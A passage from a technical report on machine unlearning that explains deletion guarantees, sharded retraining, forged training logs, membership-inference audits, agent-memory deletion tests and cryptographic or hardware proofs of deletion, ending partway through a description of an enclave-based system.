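P(unlearned model has it) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(retrained model has it) + *δ*,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. The number *e* is about 2.718. If *ε* is 0.1, the factor *e*^*ε* is about 1.105. With *δ* at zero, the 30% chance of approving the loan could then become anything from 27.1% to 33.2%. If *ε* is 5, the factor is about 148, which guarantees very little.

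The *δ* allows for rare exceptions. Suppose retraining never produces a model that reveals a certain phone number. If *δ* is zero, unlearning must never produce one either. If *δ* is 0.00001, unlearning may produce one once in 100,000 runs.

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) adapted this definition from differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result of a calculation. A proven bound is better than a good test result because it limits what any test of the unlearned model could detect, including tests nobody has invented yet.

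*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) rejects differential privacy as a substitute for deletion because it still allows each record a small influence on the model. Only *ε* = 0 would remove that influence completely, and a model trained under that limit from the start couldn't learn anything from its data.

The proofs also rarely apply to large models. According to *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026), most proofs assume that the training error is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. The error of a large neural network has a far more complicated shape, and only a few recent methods have proofs that cover it. Many popular methods have no proof, including gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set so that the model gets worse at predicting it.

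### Early methods

Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015. Xue and colleagues describe Cao and Yang's method as rewriting a learning algorithm so that it depends on a few sums calculated from the data instead of on individual records. To delete a record, the company subtracts it from the sums and updates the model, much as one can correct an average by subtracting a number from the total. This works when the sums the algorithm needs are fixed in advance. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that neural networks don't learn that way, so the method doesn't extend to the networks they studied.

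Ginart and colleagues became interested in the problem when one of them received an email from UK Biobank, which holds the genetic and medical records of half a million volunteers. Some participants had withdrawn, and researchers could no longer use their data, but they had already trained thousands of models on the Biobank's records.

"Making AI Forget You" presents two fast deletion methods for k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into groups and represents each group by its average. One rounds the averages to a grid. Removing one record from a large group usually moves the average too little to change the rounded value, so the company can leave the model as it is. If the rounded value does change, the company retrains. Across six datasets, the two methods were on average more than 100 times faster than retraining.

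Bourtoule and colleagues developed a method for neural networks, which they call SISA and which is also known as sharded retraining:

1. Divide the training data into separate parts, called shards, and train a separate model on each.
2. Feed each model its shard in slices, and save a checkpoint before adding each new slice.
3. Let the models vote on each answer.
4. To delete a record, find the one model that learned from it, return to the last checkpoint from before its slice, and retrain from there without it.

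With 20 shards of 50 slices each, a single deletion can be up to 510 times as fast as full retraining. The speedup shrinks when several people request deletion at once, because their records are in different shards. For eight requests on a dataset of shopping records, the method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Sharding did much worse on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. For 39 deletion requests it was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points because each model was trained on too few photos. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop to about two points, but sharding can't remove the influence of any of that earlier data.

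*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) identifies another gap. The original guarantee doesn't cover people who ask for deletion because of something the model revealed. Assigning records to shards independently fixes this.

Sharded retraining makes an auditor's job easier because the company can point to the one model it had to retrain. But splitting the data into 20 shards of 50 slices produces about 1,000 saved checkpoints, and any checkpoint trained on the deleted record still carries its influence. A company also has to choose the method before training. Bogen and colleagues note that nobody can add it to an existing large language model, so it can't help a regulator who wants data removed from a chatbot already in use.

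### Can weights prove which data a model learned from?

Suppose again that a model is just the average of its training data. The average is 5 whether the model is trained on 2, 4, 6 and 8 or only on 2 and 8. If the people who supplied 4 and 6 asked for deletion, the company could leave the model unchanged and truthfully say that it was identical to a retrained one. An auditor who saw only the 5 couldn't tell which numbers had been used.

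Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that neural networks have the same problem. At each training step, the developer usually adjusts the weights by an average calculated over a batch of examples. Different batches can have nearly the same average, so different data can lead to the same weights.

An auditor might therefore ask for a log of the whole training run, with its data and checkpoints, and repeat some of the steps. Thudi and colleagues show how a dishonest company could forge one:

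1. Find every step whose batch contained the unwanted record.
2. Assemble many alternative batches from the remaining data.
3. Calculate how each would have changed the weights, and choose the one that comes closest to the real change.
4. Write this batch into the log in place of the real one, and leave all the checkpoints as they were.

The company then has a log of a training run that never used the record, though the company has not changed the model. Large batches make forgery easier because their averages vary less. For a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits in batches of 1,000 images, forged steps that hid one image differed from the real ones by about 0.000001.

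Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the process and can't be read from the weights. In the averaging example, doing nothing gives the right answer when 4 and 6 must be removed, but if only the 8 had to be removed, the correct average would be 4 and the model would still hold 5. Doing nothing is therefore not an unlearning method, even though it occasionally produces the right model. On this view, a company can claim only that it ran a suitable procedure, and an auditor has to check that it did.

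### How much of this applies to large models?

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that the forgeries are usually detectable. Repeating an honest training step rarely gives exactly the same weights, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. They measured this small error on four networks. When a forger replaced every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times larger than honest rounding error in the two more precise number formats tested, and about 100 times larger in the least precise.

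Hiding a single record was easier. With the least precise format and batches of 100, some forgeries had about as little error as honest repetition. The auditor also has to set the right tolerance. Honestly repeating a step on a different type of chip can increase the error from 0.00000001 to 0.000001, so an auditor who tolerated only the smaller error would reject an honest company's log.

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) also shows mathematically that, under certain assumptions about the data, a randomly chosen record has a vanishingly small chance of working as a forgery. This suggests that accidental forgeries are unlikely, but it is much less reassuring about fraud, because the result doesn't cover deliberately engineered data.

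The basic argument still holds for large models, since a set of weights doesn't include a list of its training data. The threat to training logs is harder to judge, because the largest network Suliman and colleagues tested had fewer than six million weights. Developers of large language models typically use low-precision numbers and very large batches, both of which make forgery easier. One person's record would probably be easier to hide than a newspaper's archive, which would fill a larger share of many batches.

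An auditor can also make forgery harder by keeping hashes of the original checkpoints. A forged log reuses those checkpoints, but a company that retrained from new random weights would almost certainly have different ones.

Developers train large models in stages, which raises another difficulty. A model may first learn general language, then how to follow instructions, then how to refuse dangerous requests. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning methods that use only the forget set, such as gradient ascent. They proved for a simple type of model that if two copies learn the same data in a different order, applying the same method to both drives them further apart with every step, so the two copies can't both end up matching the same retrained model.

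Yu and colleagues then trained Llama and Qwen language models on four datasets in four different orders and made each unlearn the same dataset. The effect on their mathematics test scores differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order. Models that had learned the forget set last were generally the slowest to unlearn it. The result doesn't apply to methods that also use the retain set, prepare for deletion during training or come with a certified guarantee. But it means that a company can't rely on a method that takes little computation just because it worked on another model, and that an auditor needs to know the order of training.

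*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes checking whether a model's outputs are statistically independent of the information to be removed, instead of using a retrained model as the standard, because the auditor generally doesn't have one. Independence is easier to test, but it concerns what the model reveals rather than which data shaped it.

### Influence, knowledge and output

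The definitions above concern the influence of particular records, but people who ask for deletion often want something else. They may want a fact removed from the model, whichever records it came from, or they may only want it kept out of the model's outputs.

Suppose Maria's home address appears on five web pages in a model's training data: her old blog, a sports club's newsletter, a planning application, a people-search site and a copy of that site. She asks the company to delete her blog.

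| What the company does | Does the blog still influence the weights? | Does the model still know the address? | Can users still get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrains without the blog | No | Probably, from the other four pages | Probably |
| Retrains without all five pages | No | Probably not, unless it can infer it | Possibly, by guesswork or if someone supplies it |
| Adds a filter that blocks the address | Yes | Yes | Only by getting around the filter |

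If the company retrains the model without the blog, it has unlearned the blog exactly, but Maria may notice no difference. To remove her address from what the model knows, the company also has to find the other four pages, which may spell the street differently or never mention her full name. It then has to decide whether to delete the whole newsletter or only one line, because it needs to delete enough to remove the address without making the model lose unrelated information.

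Even then, the model might infer something about Maria from other people's data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned about many similar people. If a user types in a person's public details, the model might guess correctly about that person's health, even though the company has removed all of that person's records. A user can also put the deleted information back by pasting it into a question.

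The filter has the opposite weakness. It might stop the model from printing the address but miss a description such as "the house on the corner across from the school". It also has to recognise the address to block it, so the company may need to keep the information Maria wants deleted. If the company publishes the weights, people who download them can run the model without the filter.

Bogen and colleagues thought it unlikely that technical solutions would improve much soon. Since then, researchers have made some progress on influence. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested two of the newer methods that come with proofs, using photos and Shakespeare's plays, and found no evidence against their guarantees. The experiments were small. Even a method that perfectly removed the blog's influence would leave the other four copies of Maria's address in place.

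### Which of these does the law require?

A person's request for erasure seems to call for removing the data's influence on the model, at least if the complaint is that the company used the data without permission. Bogen and colleagues suggest that it may not matter then whether the model can still infer something about the person from lawfully used data. But they say it is unsettled how far the GDPR's right to erasure applies to trained models. California's privacy law gives companies 45 days to answer a deletion request, extendable to 90, which is very little time to retrain a large model. Some laws make exceptions where deletion would take disproportionate effort.

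Other demands concern what a model outputs. In 2019, the EU's highest court ruled on requests to remove links from Google's search results. Google had to stop showing the links in its European versions but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. If chatbots were treated similarly, a good output filter would be enough.

Copyright claims can concern either the use of a work in training or what the model produces. Removing the work doesn't settle a claim about output. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on openly licensed pictures, yet it can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures were people's holiday photos from Disney parks. An output filter doesn't fully solve the problem either, because US courts decide case by case whether two works are "substantially similar", and that judgment can't be reduced to a formula.

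The FTC's order against Everalbum goes beyond all three goals. It applies to models based on their origin, so even exact unlearning of the photos might not satisfy it. The EDPB's test of anonymity is closer to the knowledge and output goals.

Safety demands usually concern knowledge, and the forget set for knowledge is especially hard to define. A developer can remove a document that describes a dangerous virus. But Bogen and colleagues point out that a model could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from ordinary school chemistry, and few people would want a model with no knowledge of chemistry.

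Neither the GDPR nor California's privacy law sets a maximum *ε* or specifies whether approximate unlearning is enough. It can also be unclear which data belongs in the forget set. If a man asks a company to remove his photos from an image model, the request clearly covers his portraits, but it may not cover family pictures or a stranger's holiday photo with him in the background. An auditor can't settle that with a test, so the regulator has to specify in the order what the forget set includes.

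## How well do existing tests of unlearning work?

Existing tests can catch a model that has clearly failed to unlearn something, but they can't yet show that a large language model has succeeded. They work best on small models that somebody can afford to retrain without the material in question, because the retrained model shows how a model that had successfully unlearned it should behave.

Most tests are one of four types. Membership inference checks for signs that a record was in the training data. Other tests compare the model with a retrained one, check for markers planted in the data, or check whether the removed content can be recovered.

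### Membership inference

A model usually predicts text it trained on slightly better than new text. In the simplest test, the auditor measures the model's prediction error on a record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the error is low. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so a common refinement adjusts for how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

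To check unlearning, the auditor runs the test on the forget set and on a comparison group of records the model was never trained on. If the test can't distinguish the two groups, its AUC is near 0.5, which researchers often take as a sign that the model has forgotten the forget set.

These tests often fail to distinguish the groups even when nobody has deleted anything. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 tests on OLMo 2, a family of language models with fully public training data. They matched the two groups for vocabulary and, where possible, for quality and date, and discarded comparison texts that overlapped heavily with the training data. The best tests had an average AUC of only 0.68. Results improved as the models grew to 13 billion parameters, then levelled off at 32 billion.

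A more powerful test still has limited accuracy. In this test, the auditor trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the suspect model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 such models, the largest with about a billion parameters, and used 128 of them for each test. When the suspect model had trained on each record once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Repetition made records easier to detect. For one small model, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the model trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

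An auditor should first run the test on the original model. If the test can't detect the forget set there, it will also miss any trace left after unlearning.

A weak test is more useful with many records. If two groups don't really differ, chance typically moves the AUC by about 0.13 with 10 independent records in each group, but by only 0.013 with 1,000. An AUC of 0.55 could therefore easily be due to chance for one person's ten blog posts, but would be strong evidence for a newspaper's 1,000 articles, provided the comparison group was fair.

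That condition is hard to meet. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the groups, the AUC moved by up to 0.42, more than enough to reverse a test's result. Several older benchmarks compared old text that a model had probably seen with new text it couldn't have seen, so a test could score well just by separating old text from new. A newspaper would make the same mistake if it compared last year's articles with this year's.

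### Comparison with a retrained model

A model that has unlearned some data does not necessarily do badly on it, as *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (Ye, 2026) shows. Financial firms license data, and may have to stop using it when the licence expires. Ye trained 3,200 pairs of models to forecast which large American companies' shares would be most volatile over the next five days. One model in each pair trained on all the data, and the other trained without the part to be deleted, usually a whole year.

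One type of model scored 0.55 for 2020, where 1 would be a perfect ranking of the shares. A version retrained without 2020 data still scored 0.51, because it had learned most of what it needed from other years. Pushing the original model's 2020 forecasts towards random noise made it less similar to the retrained model and cut its score on new data from 0.49 to 0.42.

Ye then tried four approximate unlearning methods on three types of model. Only one of the 12 combinations stayed close to the retrained model in every period tested. Its error moved between 74% and 118% of the way from the original model's error to the retrained model's. Even this result was partly luck, because the method stopped at a preset level of error that happened to suit that model and that year.

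The pandemic year was so unusual that models retrained without it were easy to tell apart from models trained with it. For calmer years, the two groups often overlapped, even though the retrained models had never used the deleted data. Ye concludes that a test that finds no trace of the deleted data is inconclusive, because the original model may have memorised little of it.

The study also contains two practical warnings for auditors. First, data from a deleted year also appeared in the 64-day histories behind later forecasts, and removing those as well made the forget set about 25% larger. An order to "delete 2020" lets the company decide whether to remove them. Second, shares tend to move together, so hundreds of forecasts for the same day aren't independent evidence. Treating them as independent typically made the test statistic 1.9 times too large.

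When retraining isn't feasible, *Position* (2026), a paper criticising loose use of the term "machine unlearning", recommends comparing the model with the best available substitute for a retrained one and stating what that substitute is. This is sensible, but the result is unreliable if the substitute is poor.

### Planted markers and attempts at recovery

A data owner can prepare for a later audit by hiding a marker in some records. The model learns the marker during training, and after the deletion the owner checks whether the marker's effect has disappeared. *SMS* (2025) describes this general procedure.

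For example, a photographer might add a tiny pattern to 20 photos of different things and label them all "boat". Suppose a model that never saw these photos would call about one in ten marked pictures a boat. If the supposedly unlearned model does so for 18 of 20 new marked pictures, the marker has survived. Xue and colleagues also describe a version for language models, which involves hiding a watermark in text and looking for it in the model's answers.

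A marker gives the owner a clear signal without access to the weights. But the owner has to plant it before training, so it can't help a regulator who receives a complaint about an existing model. A company that spots the marker could also remove its effect but leave the influence of the photos. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite research in which a dishonest provider could game such tests.

The most direct test is to try to recover the removed content. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports consistent findings that knowledge a model appears to have lost can often return, and *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that this can happen with private information. A successful recovery is strong evidence against the company, as long as a model that never trained on the content can't produce it too, but a failed attempt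 is much weaker evidence that the content is gone.

Researchers have begun to check the tests themselves. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) examined 12 measures of unlearning using models with about a billion parameters, some of which had learned the relevant information and some of which hadn't. A good measure should separate the two groups, and its results should hold after harmless changes such as compressing the model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) did the same with 13 measures for models that handle both pictures and text. Some measures gave stable results but did poorly at separating models that had the knowledge from those that didn't. Membership inference was less stable after further training than after compression.

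### An audit that checks its own test

In *Deletion You Can Check*, Mayank Gulati and Gerhard Wunder address unfair comparison groups by checking the test itself before using it. They fine-tuned two language models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 records at a time and then tried to remove 200 of those records. The records came from a collection of scientific abstracts and a collection of books.

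Gulati and Wunder first retrained each model exactly, without the 200 records, and ran a membership test on the result. The retrained models had not seen those records during fine-tuning, so a valid test should give an AUC of about 0.5. They accepted anything from 0.45 to 0.55. With the abstracts, the AUC was about 0.47 for both models. With the books, it was 0.122 for one and 0.257 for the other, so the test would have failed two correctly unlearned models.

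The comparison books probably caused the problem. The collection's labels indicate which books a model is likely to have seen in its original training, but the two sets of books also differ in other ways. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison books with unused ones from the same pool as the forget set, one model's AUC rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this change after seeing the problem and didn't try it on the other model, so the result doesn't show that every test using these books is invalid.

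Their next step was to measure how much a model changes when nobody deletes anything. They repeated the fine-tuning with different random choices, and separately gave the original model a routine update with 200 new records. They compared the effect of each change on the forget set with the effect of exact retraining:

targeted shift = (error after the change − error before) / (error after exact retraining − error before).

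Repeating the fine-tuning produced a shift of almost zero. The routine update deleted nothing but produced a shift of 0.13 with the abstracts. An auditor who saw only that the error had risen could mistake a routine update for a partial deletion.

Only then did they judge the unlearned models. To pass, a model had to meet all of these conditions:

- Its membership AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55.
- Its targeted shift is at least 0.5 on the forget set and no more than 0.2, in either direction, on the retain set.
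- Its perplexity is at most 10% worse on both retained and new text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next, and equals *e* raised to the power of the average error.

Suppose the error on the forget set is 2.0 before unlearning and would be 2.4 after exact retraining. A method that raises it to 2.3 has a shift of 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, which is enough. If the error on the retain set rises from 2.0 to 2.06, the shift is 0.06 / 0.4 = 0.15 and perplexity gets about 6% worse, so the model passes. If it rises to 2.10, the shift is 0.25 and perplexity gets 10.5% worse, so the model fails on both shift and perplexity.

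Gulati and Wunder tried three approximate methods on the smaller model, using the abstracts, where the membership test was valid. No version of these methods passed, though exact retraining passed every time. One method alternates between unlearning the forget set and relearning the retain set. Its weak settings changed the model too little, and its strong ones damaged it. A badly damaged model can pass a membership test because it predicts everything badly. Four of the method's seven settings gave an average AUC within the accepted range but made perplexity on retained text more than 12 times worse.

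The thresholds are practical choices, and three runs of each setting on such small models can't show that these methods never work. But Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, reached a similar result with models of up to 8 billion parameters. None of the 11 methods they tested did well on all four of their criteria: forgetting, retained ability, resistance to outsiders trying to identify the removed data, and whether the company could show that it had treated that data differently.

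Such tests can also miss that a company is still running the model that learned the data. Tiwary and colleagues propose a system that drafts each answer with this original model, then rejects drafts to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability. The system matched a retrained model on two of the four measures and came close on forgetting. Like an output filter, it could mislead an auditor who saw only the answers.

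### False alarms when deletions are rare

An auditor may also want to know which records a company removed, for example to compare them with the list in an order. With copies of the model from before and after, the auditor can look for the records on which the model's error rose most. Gulati and Wunder found that this worked almost perfectly with exactly retrained models, with AUCs above 0.99, and took about 0.07 seconds per record on one chip. A more complicated method that used gradients was no more accurate.

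Even so, many of the flagged records can be wrong. The share of flags that are right, called precision, is

precision = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*),

where π is the share of records that the company deleted, *t* is the share of those that the test detects, and *f* is the share of the other records that it flags by mistake.

Suppose there is one deleted record for every 100 others, and a test has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. For every 101 records, the test produces on average 0.9 correct flags and 5 false ones. Only 0.9 / 5.9, or about 15%, of its flags are right. To raise that share to 90%, the auditor would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%.

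Gulati and Wunder project a precision of 37% to 79% for their two best detectors at this ratio. That is good enough to choose records for closer inspection but not to accuse a company of deleting the wrong ones. An auditor who searches a large archive for a few records that a company failed to remove has the same problem.

### Testing the unlearning method

Sarmasarkar and colleagues test the method that a company uses to unlearn data, by running it many times on data of the auditor's choice. Their result is a minimum value for *ε*, which limits how far the unlearned model may differ statistically from a retrained one. The audit works as follows:

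1. The auditor divides the candidate data into batches and randomly selects about half of them.
2. The auditor trains a model on the retain set and the selected batches, then uses the method to unlearn those batches.
3. Looking only at the resulting model, the auditor guesses which batches it learned and then unlearned, and which it never saw. The auditor can skip uncertain cases.
4. The auditor repeats this and converts the number of correct guesses into a minimum *ε*, with 95% confidence.

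If unlearning is perfect, the auditor can only guess at random. The researchers tried this on a small image classifier, with 4,500 photos as candidates for deletion, and on a small model trained on the lines of 300 Shakespearean roles. They used 50 runs to learn what to look for and another 10 to test three common methods that have no valid guarantee for such models:

| Method | Minimum *ε*, photos | Minimum *ε*, Shakespeare |
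|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Correction based on the curvature of the error | 142.5 | 4.18 |

Even an *ε* of 5 guarantees very little, so the photo results amount to no protection. The curvature method's proof doesn't apply here, because it assumes a bowl-shaped error. Gradient ascent looked almost perfect on Shakespeare and terrible on photos, so a good result on one kind of data is weak evidence that a method will work on another. The choice of forget set also matters. The curvature method's minimum *ε* fell from 142.5 to 10 when most pictures in the forget set were of different kinds from those in the retain set.

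A low minimum is harder to interpret than a high one. For one method with a valid proof, the audit gave a minimum of about zero even where the proof guaranteed only an *ε* of 100,000. The method may be far better than the proof guarantees, or the audit may be too weak to detect the method's faults.

This approach fits the view that unlearning is a property of the process rather than of the finished weights. But a company could pass the audit with a good method and never apply it to the model it sells, so the auditor would also need evidence of what the company ran on that model.

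### Published results that change

Shen and Li (2026), in *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, audited 263 image models that other researchers had released with their unlearning results. Besides their weights, these models store running averages of their internal activity, which they use to rescale that activity. When an unlearning method changes the weights, the averages can become out of date.

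Shen and Li kept the weights fixed and recalculated the averages from retained data, using ten different samples for each of 221 models. For 47 models, accuracy on the forget set changed by more than 1.2 percentage points. For one model, the gap between accuracy on removed photos and on new ones grew from 4.1 to 5.7 points, exceeding the benchmark's limit of 5.

Across all 263 models, 12 pass-or-fail verdicts changed. Only four of those changes were larger than the shift recalculation could cause in models with nothing removed, and only two of the four also held in all ten repetitions. The effect on verdicts was therefore real but small. Including all of the deleted data in the recalculation moved accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the data hadn't survived in the averages.

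Most language models don't store such averages, so they don't have this fault. More generally, an auditor has to test the actual model a company uses. Eight of the models whose results changed came from a method whose average result barely changed, so a study of the method alone would have missed them.

### Deletion from an agent's memory

Even a model that has perfectly unlearned some information can reveal it if the system around the model has kept a copy. Many AI agents store past conversations and summaries of them outside the model, and retrieve both when they answer.

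Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, gave agents made-up secrets, let the system summarise the conversations, and then deleted the original messages. As a control, they repeated each test with an agent that had never received the secret. A single direct question recovered the exact secret from an agent running Qwen2.5-7B in 68% of 200 cases, and in none of the 200 controls. The summaries had copied the messages word for word, which makes the result less surprising.

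In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers stored the three parts of a secret code in separate records, so a search of the memory for the complete code would have found nothing. Agents running three different models still put the code together in 62% to 99% of cases. When one part was missing, the agents never produced the whole code, but they often revealed the other two parts.

Recovery fell to zero when the system also deleted every summary based on the deleted message and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining records. This worked because the researchers had a complete record of which messages each summary used. An auditor of a commercial product would have to check whether such a record existed and was complete.

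Scoring mistakes can also hide a failure. In some tests, the agents answered in a format that the scoring program didn't recognise. Two models officially scored zero, although the secret appeared in 77 and 78 of their 104 replies. Auditors should therefore keep the original replies as well as the scores.

### Why the evidence comes from small models

Most of these studies need a model that never saw the forget set, and making one is cheap only for small models. In Ye's study, a retraining run took 3 to 18 minutes on one chip. A common estimate of the computing power needed to train a language model is

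operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

Training a model with 8 billion weights on 500 billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²² operations. The American frontier laws apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶, more than 4,000 times as many. Gulati and Wunder retrained each model three times, and a test like the one by Hayes and colleagues needs 128 reference models. Nobody is likely to pay to train that many frontier models to settle one deletion request.

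A company that can afford exact retraining for an audit could simply release the retrained model. Gulati and Wunder answer that retraining is needed only to validate the test, which an auditor could then use for many requests. This would reduce the cost, but it assumes results carry over from one request to the next. Ye found that the ranking of methods changed across model types and periods, so an auditor who validated a test on a small substitute couldn't be confident that it worked on the full-sized model.

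Fine-tuning avoids much of the expense, because researchers can start again from the same base model and know exactly which records they added. But the test covers only the influence of those added records. If a newspaper article was already in the base model's training data, retraining only the fine-tuned part leaves that earlier influence in place, and Gulati and Wunder make no claim about removing it.

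Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training data. Without that data, an auditor can't confirm that the comparison records are new to the model, or find other copies of the records that someone wants deleted. Shi and colleagues used OLMo 2 because they could search all of its training data. A regulator with the power to demand the training data could search it too, but would still lack a retrained model.

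It is also hard to predict how the tests would perform on much larger models. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of models at two sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. In each pair, one model trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with book passages, invented biographies and other material inserted up to 256 times. Models memorised the insertions less when the rest of the training data was larger, but the bigger models needed fewer repetitions to memorise them. Frontier models have more data and more parameters, so the two effects work against each other.

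Memorisation also depended on when the model saw the material. When Wei and colleagues inserted it only during the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no sign of having memorised it. A company could therefore use a record without permission, delete nothing, and still pass a test for memorisation.

Their design suggests a way to prepare for future audits that doesn't require retraining the model. They chose at random which texts to insert and which to leave out, so the omitted texts make a fair comparison group. A developer that licensed a newspaper's archive could leave a random 5% of the articles out of training and keep a sealed list of them. If the newspaper later demanded deletion, an auditor could test whether the model still treated the other 95% differently from the omitted articles. This would remove the mismatch that spoiled the test on books, though it would not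 show what a retrained model would be like and would do little for one person with a single record.

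## Can a provider prove a deletion instead of being tested for it?

If a company retrains its model without a newspaper's articles, someone who can only query the new model can't tell that it has done so. The model may still know the same news from other papers, and if it doesn't answer, a filter may be blocking the answer. Tiwary and colleagues concede that even retraining from scratch can't show an outside observer that a company has unlearned anything. An honest company therefore needs another way to show what it did.

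Test results chosen by the company are poor evidence. Xue and colleagues cite research in which a model passed one unlearning test and failed another, and they warn that a company could publish only favorable results. A proof of unlearning would instead show what the company did to the model.

### Measuring changes inside the model

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, found that a model's outputs can satisfy common deletion tests even when its internal processing has not changed. They propose that the auditor run the forget set through both the original model and the supposedly unlearned one, and compare how each model represents every record internally. A representation is a list of numbers that describes the network's activity when it processes the record. The auditor takes four measurements:

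- how much the set of most active units changes
- how far the representation as a whole turns in a new direction
- how many of the record's nearest neighbours, the reference records with the most similar representations, are replaced by others
- whether the record now fits less well among reference records of its own kind

For the third measurement, suppose the auditor lists a record's ten nearest neighbours in each model and six appear on both lists. Together the lists contain 14 different neighbours, so the change is 1 − 6/14, or about 0.57.

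Any update can alter a model's representations, so the auditor takes the same measurements on an equal number of retained records and compares the two groups. The auditor then repeatedly shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" to see how large a difference chance can produce. The model passes only if the real difference is clearly larger than that on at least two of the four measurements.

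The auditor needs to see the model's internal activity, but not its weights or training logs. In tests on image classifiers, the method accepted 98.9% of genuine deletions of a whole category and 94.9% of genuine deletions of individual images. It rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions.

The method was less good at detecting incomplete deletions. When Zhou and colleagues retrained a model after removing only 75% of the individual images on the list, it still accepted the deletion 65% of the time. They also assume that the company's system reports the model's internal activity honestly, and they do not establish whether customers use the audited model.

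### Replaying a training log

A company could let an auditor repeat parts of its training. Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Proof of Unlearning*, describe an earlier method called proof of learning, in which the developer documents the course of training so that someone else can check it. After a deletion by retraining, the check would work like this:

1. The company records the starting weights, the settings, the data in every batch and regular checkpoints.
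2. The auditor searches the recorded batches for the forget set.
3. The auditor picks some stretches of the log and repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next.
4. The auditor compares the result with the company's checkpoint, allowing for small rounding differences.

The auditor has to trust that the recorded batches are real, and the forgeries described by Thudi and colleagues exploit that trust. Random checks also work badly for a single record. Suppose a training run has 100,000 steps, and the company falsified the three that used one person's photo. An auditor who repeats 1,000 random steps has about a 3% chance of checking any of the three, and a good forgery might pass anyway. If a newspaper's articles appeared in 5,000 steps, the same auditor would repeat about 50 of them.

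Replay burdens both sides. The company has to store many checkpoints, and the auditor needs the training data, the weights and chips similar to the company's. Sharded retraining would reduce the work, but Weng and colleagues object that the auditor would still see the company's intellectual property.

### Cryptographic proofs

Two cryptographic tools can remove the need to show the auditor the data or the model. With a commitment, a company fixes data in advance without revealing them, usually by publishing a hash. If the company later uses different data, the hash won't match. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company can convince someone that a statement about the data is true without revealing them, for example, that a certain training program, run on the committed data, produced the committed model. The proof is a file that anyone can check by running a calculation.

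Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, combine these tools as follows:

1. The company and its users agree on a training method, an unlearning method and all the settings, including the source of random numbers.
2. The company publishes commitments to the model, the list of training records and a list of deleted records, which is empty at first.
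3. Whenever it trains on new data, it publishes new commitments and proves that it ran the agreed method. It also proves that none of the new records is on the deleted list.
4. When someone asks for deletion, it runs the unlearning method, moves the record to the deleted list and proves that it did both correctly.
5. The person receives a short proof that their record is on the deleted list. Since the two lists can't overlap, the record is no longer in the training set.

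Somebody has to check every later update too, or the company could quietly put the record back. An auditor could do these checks for all users.

The company would have to break the hash function or the proof system to fake a proof, so nobody has to take the company's word for it. But it could delete a photo and add the same photo again under an invented user's name, because the system identifies each record partly by its owner. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat this problem as out of scope and note that an honest user might happen to have the same data.

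The proof also can't make a poor unlearning method effective. Eisenhofer and colleagues tried three methods of removing ten records from a simple statistical model trained on 100. Proving that they had retrained without the ten records took 4 minutes 58 seconds. A method that subtracts the changes those records had directly caused took 2 minutes 18 seconds to prove, and a form of gradient ascent took 53 seconds. Only retraining removes the records' influence completely, but it takes the longest to prove, which gives a company a reason to choose a weaker method. A regulator that accepted such proofs would also have to specify the method.

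The largest neural network tested had four hidden units and about 50 weights. Proving that it was trained on 100 records took 24 minutes on a server with 256 gigabytes of memory, and checking the proof took almost seven minutes.

### Secure hardware

A secure enclave can produce similar evidence with much less computation. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a statement about the program it ran, using a secret key that the program's operator can't read. Anyone who trusts the chip's manufacturer can check the signature.

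Weng and colleagues built such a system with Intel chips and sharded retraining:

1. The enclave makes a short fingerprint of each training record and trains the model one slice of data at a time. It saves a checkpoint after each slice.
2. It signs a statement linking the finished model to those records. Without this step, the company could perform the deletion on a decoy that had never learned the data.
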